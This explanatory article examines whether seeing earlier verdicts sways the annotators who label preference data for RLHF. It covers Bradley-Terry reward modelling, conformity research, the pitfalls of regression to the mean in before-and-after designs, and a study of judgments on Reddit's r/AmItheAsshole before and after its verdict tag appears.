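# Do earlier verdicts sway the people who label AI preferences? Anchoring, before-and-after evidence and RLHF data collection

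## What is a preference label, and how could other people's judgments get into it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system with a reward learned from people's judgments of its outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores behavior, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Nobody knows how to write that rule for much of what people want from a chatbot, such as tact or clarity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method back to work from 2011 on systems that inferred their objective from comparisons between behaviors rather than numerical rewards.

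RLHF trains a model using preference labels, each of which records which of two AI responses a person judged better. The people who produce the labels, usually for pay, are called annotators. Their labels take the place of a rule for judging responses that nobody could write, so anything that changes the labels also changes what the model is trained to do. Annotators might label differently if they see other people's verdicts.

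### From two poems to a trained model

*Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF gives an example of the choice annotators face. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT with GPT-4o received the same request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Poem A, in neat rhymed couplets, describes a fish that finds endless wonders in a small round bowl. Poem B rhymes more loosely and plays on the idea that a goldfish has three seconds of memory, so each circuit of the bowl feels new. An annotator reads both and picks one, though neither is correct or incorrect.

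That choice is used in the second of three training steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives rounded figures for the amount of data used in each step for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way.

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers, about 10,000 of them. One example might be the goldfish request together with a well-made poem.
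2. Annotators compare pairs of responses, about 100,000 comparisons in all. Developers use the labels to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score.
3. The language model answers another 100,000 or so prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty (the KL penalty, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved) keeps the language model close to its state after step one.

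In the third step, the reward model scores answers using only what it learned from the labels, and nobody reads the answers to correct the scores. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labeled pairs, a method called direct preference optimization, but that training still depends on the same labels.

A preference label records little of the annotator's judgment. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a typical entry in a preference dataset consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. Annotators often give more detail than that. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes an early Anthropic interface with an eight-point scale, running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, and notes that the developers still reduced the answers to a binary signal before training the reward model.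 The label also shows only which of the two responses was preferred, and both could be bad.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

To turn choices into scores, most developers use a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

P is the probability that an annotator picks response A over response B for a given prompt. The reward scores of the two responses, r_A and r_B, can be any numbers, positive or negative, and their difference, r_A − r_B, is the reward gap. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where e ≈ 2.718, converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

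If the two poems have equal scores, the predicted probability that an annotator picks poem A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by 1, 88% if A leads by 2 and 95% if A leads by 3, and falls to 27% if B leads by 1. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of 105 and 104. A reward score therefore means nothing by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons, "not an absolute measurement device".

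In training, developers use the formula in reverse, starting with the labels and looking for scores that would make them likely. The loss for each pair is −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the annotator chose poem A. If the reward model already scored A higher by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it scored B higher by 1, the loss is 1.31, and the training algorithm adjusts the model more strongly. With many labels on a single pair, and nothing else constraining the scores, the best-fitting gap between the scores depends only on the vote share. If 75% of annotators choose A, the gap is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1.

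The formula is a simplification even when annotators work independently. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways that preferences are known to violate it. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that circle. Annotators also differ in taste, and pairwise choices alone cannot reveal which kinds of annotator a dataset contains. Both problems concern the preferences themselves, whereas other people's verdicts raise doubt about whether the label records the annotator's preference at all.

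### The independence assumption

The right-hand side of the formula depends only on the prompt and the two responses. It has no term for time pressure, pay, or whatever else was on the screen. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) formally assume that the label is a random draw whose probability depends only on the prompt and the two responses. They remark that the field has "(unconsciously)" built its mainstream reward models on this assumption. Lambert makes a similar point informally in the lecture. The single score reflects helpfulness, tone and length, but also the interface and whatever the framing of the comparison nudged annotators toward.

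The second half of the assumption is about how labels relate to one another. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), a statistical paper on human coding of texts and images, calls it "independent coding", meaning that each coder works only from the item and the coders' mistakes are independent of each other. Under both halves of the assumption, each label is an independent reading of the two responses.

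Much of the value of collecting several labels depends on annotators judging independently. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that if a share p of the population prefers poem A, and m annotators drawn at random label the pair independently, the average of their labels is an unbiased estimate of p with variance p(1 − p)/m. For p = 0.6, the typical error is about 15 percentage points with ten labels and 5 points with a hundred.

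Suppose the first of ten annotators labels the poems blind, meaning without seeing anyone else's judgment, and the other nine see that choice and copy it. The dataset then has ten labels but only as much information as one. Real influence would presumably be weaker than copying, so the ten labels would be worth somewhere between one and ten independent labels, but a developer who counts votes would see only strong agreement. Statistical tools for combining labels can fail in the same way. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) works through a case with three language models as judges, in which a method that assumes independence treats their agreement as several separate pieces of evidence and arrives at the wrong label. The same arithmetic applies to human judges.

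Labels can lose information or become biased, and collecting more of them does not reliably fix either problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), a paper on stress among annotators, distinguishes the two. Correlation between annotators lowers the effective number of labels. Influences that push people in different directions act like noise and average out as labels accumulate, but an influence that pushes most people the same way remains after averaging, even if the annotators never affect one another. The paper proposes a hypothesis about stress and does not measure the size of the effect, but the same reasoning applies to a verdict shown on a screen. If every annotator of the goldfish pair sees that B is ahead, the verdict pushes them in a common direction.

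### Three reasons a judgment might move

From here on, "anchoring" means any shift in a person's judgment toward an earlier judgment they were shown, whatever the psychological cause. Psychologists often use the word more narrowly, for a shift toward a number. That narrower effect, numerical anchoring, is one of three causes we should distinguish.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the classic demonstration of anchoring. Participants watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on, and then estimated the exact percentage. The median estimate was 45% among people who saw the wheel stop at 65, and 25% among those who saw it stop at 10. The number gave participants no information about the United Nations, and they had no social reason to agree with it. The closest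 equivalent for an annotator would be a vote share such as "80% preferred B" shown above an eight-point scale. It is less clear how far the effect extends to a simple choice between two poems, because the annotator has no number to adjust.

Informational influence gives people a reason to change their judgment. The psychologists Deutsch and Gerard defined it in 1955 as an influence to accept information from another person "as evidence of reality", according to *Fatigued individuals show increased conformity in virtual meetings*. An annotator who leans toward poem A may learn that four of five colleagues chose B. The annotator may then look again and notice the joke about memory, or simply trust that the colleagues saw something. Neither reaction is foolish, particularly when the responses make factual claims that the annotator cannot check.

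Normative influence is pressure to meet other people's expectations, which comes from wanting to fit in or fearing a penalty for standing out. For example, paid annotators could get less work if their labels stray from the consensus.

The best-known evidence of conformity comes from Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, which Franzen and Mader (2023) describe and repeat in *The power of social influence*. Each participant sat among six to eight people who were secretly working for the experimenter and said which of three lines matched a reference line. In the critical rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer aloud first. Asch's 123 participants erred in 36.8% of those rounds. Franzen and Mader recruited 210 participants in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when correct answers earned money. They also found 38% conformity on political statements, which have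 no correct answer. Choosing between poems is more like judging those statements than matching lines.

Since the correct line was obvious, researchers usually attribute Asch's result to normative influence alone. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, think this is too simple, and point to a variation in which participants heard the group's answers but gave their own in private. Conformity dropped from 43% to 12.5%, while people under no group pressure made errors 1% of the time. The drop indicates how much of the conformity depended on answering in public, and the conformity that remained suggests that some participants took the group's answers as information.

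Their own experiment measured both influences in the same people. Twenty-one women judged the shade of a gray square on a 100-point scale after three confederates, whose answers in the critical rounds were about 15 points off. When participants typed their answers privately, the false answers shifted their judgments by 1.5 points. Answering aloud added another 2.8 points. With so few participants, the difference between the two figures could be chance, so the experiment is better evidence that both influences exist than that one is stronger. *Norm compliance affects perceptual decisions through modulation of a starting point bias* favors the informational explanation more strongly and suggests that the group's answers biased Asch's participants toward one option before they had weighed what they saw. Researchers still disagree about why Asch's participants conformed, which is a reason for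 caution about inferring annotators' motives from their labels. Someone labeling alone at a screen is in something like the private condition, unless a supervisor compares the labels with the consensus.

### One record for every cause

Suppose three annotators would each have chosen poem A without seeing earlier verdicts, but they see that 80% of earlier annotators preferred B, and they all click B. The first was swayed by the figure itself, the second concluded that B must have merits, and the third did not want to disagree with the majority. Each click adds the same entry to the dataset, with B preferred and A rejected, as would a click from an annotator who liked B from the start.

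Nothing else in the data is likely to distinguish these causes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that RLHF datasets typically contain the prompt, the responses and the choice, often a timestamp and sometimes an annotator's identifier, but usually no record of what the annotator had seen before. To separate the causes, a researcher has to vary the conditions under which people answer. Letting people answer privately weakens normative pressure, and showing them a number they know is random removes any informational reason to follow it. The distinction matters in practice because promising annotators that nobody will check their labels against the consensus might ease their fear of a penalty without affecting the other two causes.

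Reducing ratings to a binary label also hides some of the effect of anchoring. On an eight-point scale where 1 to 4 favor A and 5 to 8 favor B, seeing an earlier verdict could move an annotator from 1 to 4 without changing the label, while a move from 4 to 5 would reverse it. Anchoring is therefore most likely to show up in the labels of close pairs, where a small change in rating is enough to reverse the label.

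### What the annotator might see

An aggregate display is anything shown to a judge that sums up earlier judgments. A single earlier label or a model's suggestion is not a summary in the strict sense, but either can sway an annotator in a similar way, so both belong in the same list. For the goldfish pair the possibilities would look like this:

| Form of display | What might appear beside the poems | What it leaves out |
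|---|---|---|
| One earlier label | "Previous annotator: B" | Whether anyone else would agree |
| Majority tag | "Consensus: B" | The margin, which could be 51% or 95% |
| Vote share | "80% preferred B" | The number of voters and how sure they were |
| Vote share with stated confidence | "80% preferred B; average confidence 6 out of 10" | The voters' reasons |
| A model's suggested label | "Suggested: B" | How often the model is right, and what it learned from |

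These forms probably don't all influence annotators for the same reasons. Only two of them show the annotator a vote share. A majority tag resembles an official answer, so it might create normative pressure. Group size can matter too. In the experiment by Sowden and colleagues, the public shift toward the false answers grew from 3.3 points with two confederates to 4.3 with three. "80%" could mean four people out of five or four hundred out of five hundred, and an annotator who treats the figure as evidence should weigh the two differently. A model's suggestion involves no colleagues to please, but it may still reflect other people's verdicts if the model learned from earlier human labels.

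How much any of these displays can sway annotators depends on how firm their own judgment is. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF rests on an unspoken theory of measurement, in which people hold a preference about each response, the task captures it, and aggregation recovers the signal. They accept that this works tolerably well where one response is clearly better. Elsewhere it can fail badly even without a display. In PRISM, a public dataset of human ratings, they found an annotator who had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Someone with so little to go on has little reason to resist a tag reading "Consensus: B", and the resulting label may no longer measure the responses.

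## What can a comparison of judgments before and after a verdict prove?

Suppose a developer starts showing annotators a majority tag halfway through a labeling project. Before the change, 60% of labels on the goldfish pair favor poem B, and afterward 70% do. The tag may have swayed annotators, or the later annotators may have liked B more anyway. The comparison's strength as evidence depends on who answers before and after, and on what would have happened without the tag. Researchers have used three designs, which differ in how well they address these two problems.

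### Different people before and after

In the simplest design, one group of people judges an item, a verdict is published, and a different group then judges the same item. The researcher calculates the difference between the two groups in the share choosing each answer, which is 10 percentage points in the example. This difference equals the effect of the verdict only if the second group would have judged the item the same way as the first had there been no verdict.

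*Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025) compares judgments on a Reddit forum before and after the forum posts its verdict, which it does 18 hours into each discussion. Only 1% of users judged again after the verdict, so the data can show little about whether individuals changed their minds.

Several other things could produce a difference:

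- **Who takes part.** People who comment within the first hour may differ from those who find the discussion the next day.
- **Time trends.** Judgments can drift as a discussion ages, for example if early commenters settle the easy points and later arrivals come to argue about the rest.
- **Comment ordering.** If the platform puts popular comments at the top, a late visitor reads the majority's best arguments first, and those could persuade without any help from the tag.

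People who judged before the verdict may not have judged independently either. If they could read each other's comments from the start, the comparison measures at most what an official verdict adds to the influence of those comments.

The design does have the advantage that forum users don't know a researcher will study them, so they have no reason to guess what the researcher wants. Most of them also have no earlier answer of their own to defend.

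### Regression discontinuity and placebo thresholds

Regression discontinuity separates a sudden change from a gradual one. The economists Lee and Lemieux trace it to Thistlethwaite and Campbell's 1960 study of merit awards, which students received if their test score passed a cutoff. Students who just missed the award were a good comparison for students who just earned it, so a gap between the two groups' later results probably came from the award.

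For a public verdict, time replaces the test score. The researcher fits one line to the judgments in the hours before the disclosure and another to those in the hours after it, then measures the gap between the lines at the moment of disclosure. Suppose support for B rises by one point an hour whether or not there is a tag. Comparing average support in the 12 hours before and the 12 hours after would show a difference of 12 points. The two fitted lines would meet, however, so regression discontinuity would correctly estimate an effect of zero.

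Time is harder to work with than a test score, however. In *Regression Discontinuity in Time*, Hausman and Rapson (2017) warn that researchers often rely on observations far from the threshold, which can make a curved trend look like a jump, and that estimates can go wrong if each observation depends on the ones before it. They consider the method closer to an event study, which compares outcomes before and after a dated event. A forum with thousands of discussions reduces the first problem because each discussion has its own threshold and adds a few judgments close to it.

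A placebo threshold is a moment when nothing happened, which the researcher treats as the time of disclosure when repeating the analysis. Goglia and colleagues did this with their main statistical model at 6 and 12 hours. If an equally large shift appears at a placebo threshold, the method is detecting something other than the verdict's effect. A shift that appears only at the real threshold is hard to explain by gradual drift.

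Neither technique helps if the disclosure changes who takes part. For example, a tag reading "Consensus: B" might make people who agree with it feel they have nothing to add, so they stop commenting. The share of comments supporting A would then jump when the tag appears, even though nobody had changed their mind. The placebo thresholds would show no such jump, because no tag appears there to keep anyone silent. A researcher can check whether visible traits of the commenters, such as account age, also jump when the tag appears, but the relevant traits may not be visible. Goglia and colleagues give self-selection and comment ordering as reasons not to read their results as causal.

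### The same people, asked twice

A researcher can avoid changes in the crowd by following the same individuals. Each person answers without seeing other people's judgments, then sees those judgments in aggregate and answers again. The switch rate is the share of judgments that change between the two answers. A change in who takes part cannot explain this rate if few people drop out in between, and neither can the order of comments if the researcher controls what appears on the screen.

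The switch rate estimates how often people change their answer when asked again after seeing a display. Some would have changed it anyway. The PRISM annotator gave one greeting three different ratings without seeing a display, and a second reading can reveal something a person missed the first time. People may also guess what the researcher wants, since showing them a vote share and then immediately repeating the question strongly hints that they should change their answer.

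On the other hand, having already answered can make people less likely to switch. Someone who chose poem A a minute ago may stick with it to avoid seeming fickle, or may repeat the remembered answer rather than think again. A raw switch rate can therefore overstate or understate the display's influence.

The direction of the switches does not prove that a display influenced people. Even without any influence, people in the minority can switch much more often than people in the majority, because random inconsistency need not affect both sides equally. A small calculation shows why.

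### Why the minority seems to move

Suppose 1,000 people are asked twice which of two poems they prefer. Of these, 800 prefer poem A and 200 prefer poem B. Each time, 10% of answers are wrong because someone misreads a line or clicks the wrong button, and an error the first time doesn't affect the chance of an error the second time. Nobody is shown a verdict, and nobody's preference changes.

In the first round, 720 of the 800 people who favor A say A, and 80 say B by mistake. Of the 200 who favor B, 180 say B and 20 say A. That makes 740 answers for A and 260 for B. Nearly a third of the B answers come from people who favor A, while under 3% of the A answers come from people who favor B.

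Now everyone answers again.

- **People who first said B (260).** Of the 80 who favor A, 72 now say so. Of the 180 who favor B, 18 say A by mistake. In total 90 people switch, or 35%.
- **People who first said A (740).** Of the 20 who favor B, 18 now say so. Of the 720 who favor A, 72 say B by mistake. Again 90 people switch, but that is only 12%.

This is regression to the mean. Unusual first answers tend to give way to more typical ones because unusual answers are more often mistakes. "Minority judges moved to the majority" would accurately describe these data but prove nothing about social influence. Equal numbers of judges moved in each direction, so the totals stayed at 740 and 260.

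### The same error in conformity research

Psychologists have made this mistake with rating scales. In a common experiment, participants rate the attractiveness of faces, see a supposed group rating after each one, and later rate the faces again. The computer generates the group rating by adding or subtracting a few points from the participant's own. Because the scale has a maximum, a face with a very high first rating can only receive a lower group rating. In *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* (2016), the computer could show a lower group rating only for faces that the child had first rated 4 or more. High ratings tend to fall the second time anyway, which looks like conformity.

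Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies*, exposed the problem by withholding the group ratings. Thirteen students rated 280 faces on an eight-point scale. After each rating, the experimenters told them that a group rating was on the screen but they would not be able to see it. The computer still assigned a group rating to every face. Half an hour later the students rated the faces again, and the standard analysis showed a strong tendency to move toward the group ratings they had never seen (p < 0.001).

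The apparent conformity vanished when Yu and Chen took the first rating into account. In a regression, the coefficient linking the later change to the gap between the group's rating and the student's own fell from 0.082 to 0.005. The apparent conformity also vanished when they compared only sets of faces with similar first ratings. This shows that the usual analysis can detect influence where there was none. Thirteen students are too few to settle much about conformity in general, however, and Yu and Chen say their result does not mean that earlier findings are entirely an artifact. They recommend a control group with random assignment, but consider it insufficient unless researchers also exclude extreme first ratings.

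Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, then ran the experiment with a proper control group. They had 54 students rate 180 faces twice and randomly assigned them either to see group ratings or to see none. For the students who saw none, the computer drew group ratings but kept them hidden. Both groups appeared to conform, but the pattern was significantly stronger among those who had seen the ratings, so the ratings had some real influence beyond the statistical artifact.

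They also object to relying on corrections after the fact. People may consider the group's rating more carefully when their own was extreme, so discarding extreme ratings could also discard some real conformity. With a control group, researchers don't have to guess how much to remove.

### Adding a re-asked control group

A re-asked control group answers twice without seeing any display. The full design then runs as follows:

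1. Everyone gives a blind answer.
2. Chance decides who sees the display and who does an unrelated task of similar length.
3. Everyone answers the same question again.
4. The researcher calculates the switch rate in each group and subtracts.

**Effect of the display = switch rate with the display − switch rate in the re-asked control group**

*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a moral-dilemma experiment in which 8.9% of verdicts changed after people saw vote shares, compared with 3.2% in the control group. Ordinary inconsistency and second thoughts occur in both groups, so subtracting the control rate removes them and leaves an effect of 5.7 percentage points.

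A single switch rate can still hide most of what happened. In the worked example, 35% of the minority and 12% of the majority switched. Suppose those 1,000 people were the control group, and that in a second group of the same size, which saw "Consensus: A", 45% of the minority and 9% of the majority switched. About 117 people in the second group would have moved to A and 67 to B, for a total of 184 switches, against 180 in the control group. The overall switch rate would be only 0.4 points higher, even though the display raised the minority's rate by 10 points and lowered the majority's by 3, and support for A grew by a net 50 people.

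The researcher therefore has to split the control group into majority and minority too, and compare each part with its counterpart in the group that saw the display. This needs no extra data, because the control participants' first answers show which side they were on. Chen and colleagues compare majority and minority participants but report a single figure for the whole control group, so their comparison does not show how often the minority would have reconsidered without the display.

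Splitting the judges into groups makes the estimate less precise. With 260 minority judges in each group, the 10-point effect has a margin of error of about 8 points, and a project with a few dozen annotators could not detect it.

Random assignment only partly solves two of the earlier problems. Both groups may wonder why the question is repeated, but only one has seen a display that hints at a desired answer, so subtracting one group's change from the other's cannot remove the effect of guessing what that answer is. The other problem is people's wish to stay consistent. The design estimates how far a display changes an answer someone has already given, but an annotator who sees the tag before choosing has no earlier answer to defend and may be easier to sway. Measuring that influence requires a simpler experiment that randomly assigns who sees the tag before giving their only label, then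 compares the share of labels for A in the two groups.

### True vote shares and randomized ones

A developer may also want to know whether showing people a 90% majority sways them more than showing a 60% majority. Displaying each item's true vote share and checking whether switching rises with the size of the opposing majority can't show this on its own, because regression to the mean produces the same pattern even when nobody sees the votes. The table repeats the earlier calculation, with the same 10% error rate, for items with different levels of agreement.

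| People who favor A | First answers for A | Switch from B to A | Switch from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 21% | 16% |
| 80% | 74% | 35% | 12% |
| 90% | 82% | 50% | 11% |
| 95% | 86% | 64% | 10% |

In every row, 9% of all the people asked switch in each direction, and that 9% is a larger fraction of the minority when the minority is smaller. If a researcher showed people the true shares, the minority's switch rate would rise from 21% to 64% as the majority grew, and the researcher could easily mistake this for a response to the shares shown.

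Researchers can randomly choose who sees vote shares, but when they show the true shares, the item and the participant's first answer completely determine the number shown. Chen and colleagues showed true Reddit shares and coded them relative to each participant's first verdict. Their experiment can therefore provide stronger evidence that showing vote shares changed judgments than it can about the effect of a larger opposing share.

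A control group split by item and first answer would remove the pattern in the table, but the items would still differ. When 95% of people prefer one response, the other may contain a plain mistake that many would notice if anything prompted them to look again. A larger shift on that item could come from seeing the 95% figure or from how easy the mistake is to find, so the effect of the share is still confounded with differences between items.

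To separate the two, the researcher has to vary the share while holding the item fixed. Before anyone answers, the researcher could randomly assign half the participants to see "80% preferred A" and the other half to see "80% preferred B" for the same pair, though at least one of these figures must be false. The researcher then compares people who gave the same first answer but saw different figures.

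A more honest version shows each participant ten real votes drawn at random from a larger pool. If 74% of the pool chose A, most participants would see between five and nine votes for A, and the differences between participants' samples would be due to chance. But these samples would almost never show a large majority for B, so they cannot test how people respond to a strong consensus for the less popular answer.

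## What happened on Reddit once the majority verdict was shown?

Goglia and colleagues compared judgments on the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole before and after a public verdict. They found small shifts, some toward the verdict and some away from it. The meaning of those shifts depends partly on how the forum reaches a verdict.

### How the forum reaches a verdict

Each post describes a conflict from the author's own life and asks whether the author was in the wrong. One author in the study had taken the largest slice of pizza because they had paid for it. Readers answer in the comments with one of four labels:

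- **YTA** ("You're the Asshole"): the author is at fault.
- **NTA** ("Not the Asshole"): the author is not at fault.
- **ESH** ("Everyone Sucks Here"): everyone involved is at fault.
- **NAH** ("No Assholes Here"): nobody is at fault.

YTA and ESH blame the author, while NTA and NAH clear them. A fifth label, INFO, asks for more detail. The rules tell people to put exactly one label in a comment that replies directly to the post, and to upvote comments they agree with. Downvotes are only for off-topic or abusive comments. After 18 hours, a bot displays the winning label as a tag near the post's title. People can still comment after that, but their labels no longer count.

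Researchers describe the bot's method differently. According to Goglia and colleagues, it adds up the upvotes for all comments with the same label and picks the label with the highest total. Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, describe a simpler rule: the post gets the label of its highest-scoring comment. Mellody (2025), in *Whether groups value agreement or dissent depends on the strength of consensus*, also describes the simpler rule. Mellody calculated the verdict both ways and the results matched in 97% of posts, so the difference rarely matters. It could matter on a close post. If the top comment says NTA and has 900 upvotes, while five YTA comments have 300 each, the tag would be NTA if only the top comment counts, but YTA if the bot adds up the votes.

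Neither rule gives a true majority. A reader can upvote several comments, including ones with different labels, and may upvote a comment because it is funny or well written. Early comments also have longer to collect votes. In data from the forum's bot for November 2022 to early April 2023, the top comment appeared on average 14.5 minutes after the post, before many people could have read the story and replied.

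Another problem is that, with four labels, a verdict can win with less than half the votes. If 40% of voters choose NTA, 35% YTA and 25% ESH, the post is tagged NTA even though 60% of voters blamed the author.

### Which discussions the study covers

For *Structure and dynamics of growing networks of Reddit threads* (2024), Goglia and Vega ran ten searches in September and October 2023 for the forum's highest-scoring posts over periods ranging from one week to several years. They collected 6,366 threads containing almost 6.4 million comments.

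The results come mostly from very popular posts where the forum sided with the poster. These threads average about 1,000 comments each, compared with about 83 in the collection of 108,307 posts that Nguyen and colleagues assembled. About 80% of the threads ended with the verdict NTA, compared with the 55% that Nguyen and colleagues found for posts from 2019.

For their main analysis, Goglia and colleagues kept only threads with at least 50 comments after the verdict, which left 4,695 threads and about 4 million comments. In an earlier version of the paper, Mellody counted 7.7 million comments from 2022 that judged the poster YTA or NTA, and 93% of them came within the first 18 hours, so people who judge after the verdict are a small minority and may be unrepresentative.

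### Disagreement did not fall

If people conformed to the verdict, disagreement should fall once the tag appeared. Goglia and colleagues measured disagreement with entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a set of answers is spread:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of judgments with a given label, and the sum runs over all labels. The researchers rescaled the result so that 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means all the labels are equally common. With four labels, an 80–20 split between NTA and YTA scores 0.36 and a 50–50 split scores 0.5.

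Average disagreement stayed roughly level after 18 hours for all four verdicts. It was higher in ESH and NAH threads than in the others, even before the verdict. The average emotional tone of the comments did not change either.

This result is weaker evidence against conformity than it looks. The researchers updated the entropy with each new comment, but always calculated it over the whole thread. Suppose a thread has 1,000 judgments split 80–20 when the tag appears, and the next 100 people all side with the majority. Disagreement would fall only from 0.36 to 0.34. A level line therefore shows that the discussion as a whole did not converge, but many of the newcomers could still have conformed.

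### Something changed at around 18 hours

The researchers ran a second test using only comments close to the verdict. In each of 800 threads, they split the last 100 comments before the verdict into two blocks of 50 and used the first 50 comments after it as a third block. They calculated each label's share of the comments in every block, then compared how those shares were distributed across threads.

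The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distributions in the two blocks before the verdict were almost identical, with statistics between 0.01 and 0.03. Between the second block and the third, which came after the verdict, the statistic was 0.14 for YTA, 0.27 for each of the other three labels and 0.38 for comments with no label.

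This is good evidence that comments changed at about the time of the verdict, but the statistic doesn't show in which direction. It can also be large when few comments change. For comments with contradictory labels, which are rare, the statistic was 0.31. A difference of one comment in 50 in about a third of the threads could produce that value.

The researchers also fitted a Bayesian regression, which gives a range of plausible values for each estimate. For every label, and for comments with no label or contradictory ones, it predicts the share after the verdict from the share before:

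expected share after = α + β × (share before − average share before)

Each verdict has its own α and β. α is the expected later share in a thread whose earlier share was average, and β measures how closely later judgments follow earlier ones. For YTA judgments, β was clearly above zero when the verdict was YTA or ESH, but not when it was NTA or NAH. Goglia and colleagues conclude from such patterns that later commenters tend to judge in the same general direction as the verdict, positive or negative, even when they choose a different label.

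β could be positive even if the tag had no influence, because both groups of commenters read the same story. If most early readers blamed the pizza eater, most later readers probably would too. The placebo thresholds are more informative. A shared story alone would not explain why the estimates were much smaller at 6 and 12 hours than at 18 hours.

But the forum also stops counting labels at 18 hours, so people who know this have less reason to include one, whichever verdict the tag shows. Because voting is still open at 6 and 12 hours, the placebo thresholds cannot separate the effect of the tag from the effect of the deadline.

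### How large were the shifts?

The most direct estimates come from the regression discontinuity analysis, which covers about 3 million comments posted within 12 hours before or after the verdict. The researchers ran it separately for each verdict and type of comment.

The preprint's appendix seems to have swapped the headings for NTA and NAH. The results headed NAH cover 2.1 million comments, although only 187 collected threads had that verdict, compared with 5,189 for NTA. The text also describes a strong move from positive to negative judgments in NAH threads, but that pattern appears under the NTA heading. Similarly, the text lists the verdicts on everyone involved as "ESH and NTA", which must mean ESH and NAH. The table below corrects the headings.

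| Verdict shown | Comments | Jump in matching judgments | Hourly trend in matching judgments, before → after | Matching judgments after 12 hours, compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | 699,109 | +1.26 | −0.32 → −0.22 | about +2.5 |
| NTA | 2,148,633 | +0.75 | −0.31 → −0.06 | about +3.8 |
| ESH | 114,286 | −0.42 | −0.03 → −0.06 | about −0.8 |
| NAH | 60,166 | +0.51 | −0.07 → −0.16 | about −0.6 |

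All changes are in percentage points of all comments, including those without a label. The last column combines the jump with the change in trend by comparing the fitted line 12 hours after the verdict with where the earlier line would have been if it had continued.

Matching judgments were slightly more common than expected from the earlier trend after a verdict on the author alone (YTA or NTA), but slightly less common after a verdict on everyone (ESH or NAH). Goglia and colleagues base this mixed result on the slopes. The jumps alone look more like conformity, since matching judgments rose at the moment of disclosure for every verdict except ESH.

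The shifts are small, and the reported margins understate the uncertainty. For YTA, the 95% interval for the jump is 1.08 to 1.45 points. The calculation treats comments as independent, but those in the same thread share a story and often respond to one another. This matters most for ESH and NAH, which each had fewer than 200 threads in the whole collection.

The slower decline in YTA and NTA judgments may also be partly or entirely an effect of averaging. The plots for this analysis show cumulative averages, in which each point includes all the earlier comments. If the regressions used the same figures, the trends would tend to flatten as a thread aged, because each new comment changes the average less than the one before. A sudden change among new commenters would also look gradual, so the estimated jumps could be too small.

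### More comments without a judgment

About half of all comments in the dataset contain no label. That share was higher after the verdict, and Goglia and colleagues attribute most of the overall difference between the two periods to this increase. Every label became less common as more people commented without judging. The researchers suggest that publishing the majority's view makes people less interested in judging but still willing to discuss the post.

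The regression discontinuity results make it hard to attribute this change to the tag. Before the verdict, the share of comments without a label was already rising by about a quarter of a point per hour in YTA and NTA threads, which supply 94% of the comments in the analysis. It rose more slowly afterward. When the verdict was shown, the share immediately fell by 0.74 points in YTA threads, 0.36 in NTA threads and 4.68 in NAH threads. It jumped only in ESH threads, by 0.85 points.

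These estimates are hard to reconcile with the comparison of 50-comment blocks, where unlabeled comments changed the most. Cumulative averages might explain some of the conflict. Unlabeled comments were more common after the verdict, but it is much less clear that the verdict caused the increase.

There are other possible causes. The rules call for labels only in direct replies to the post, so the labeled share would fall if more of the later comments were replies to other commenters. Goglia and Vega found that the part of the discussion centered on the post grew two to three times as fast as the rest, a larger difference than in other Reddit communities. They also found that people in more divided threads commented more but were less inclined to judge. Someone who arrives late and agrees with the top comment can also upvote it instead of commenting.

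Whatever its cause, the rise in unlabeled comments makes it harder to test whether the verdict sways commenters, because people who agree with the verdict may be the ones who stop giving labels.

### Is this anti-conformity?

In the abstract of their article, published in *EPJ Data Science* in May 2026, Goglia and colleagues say their results show "anti-conformity behaviors". This means that people move away from a view because the majority holds it, which goes further than independence. The researchers suggest that anonymous users care less about approval and so feel freer to contradict the group.

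There is little evidence for this. The body of the paper reports no collective conformity or anti-conformity, which fits the figures better. Disagreement neither rose nor fell overall, and in the two largest groups of threads the estimated shift was toward the verdict.

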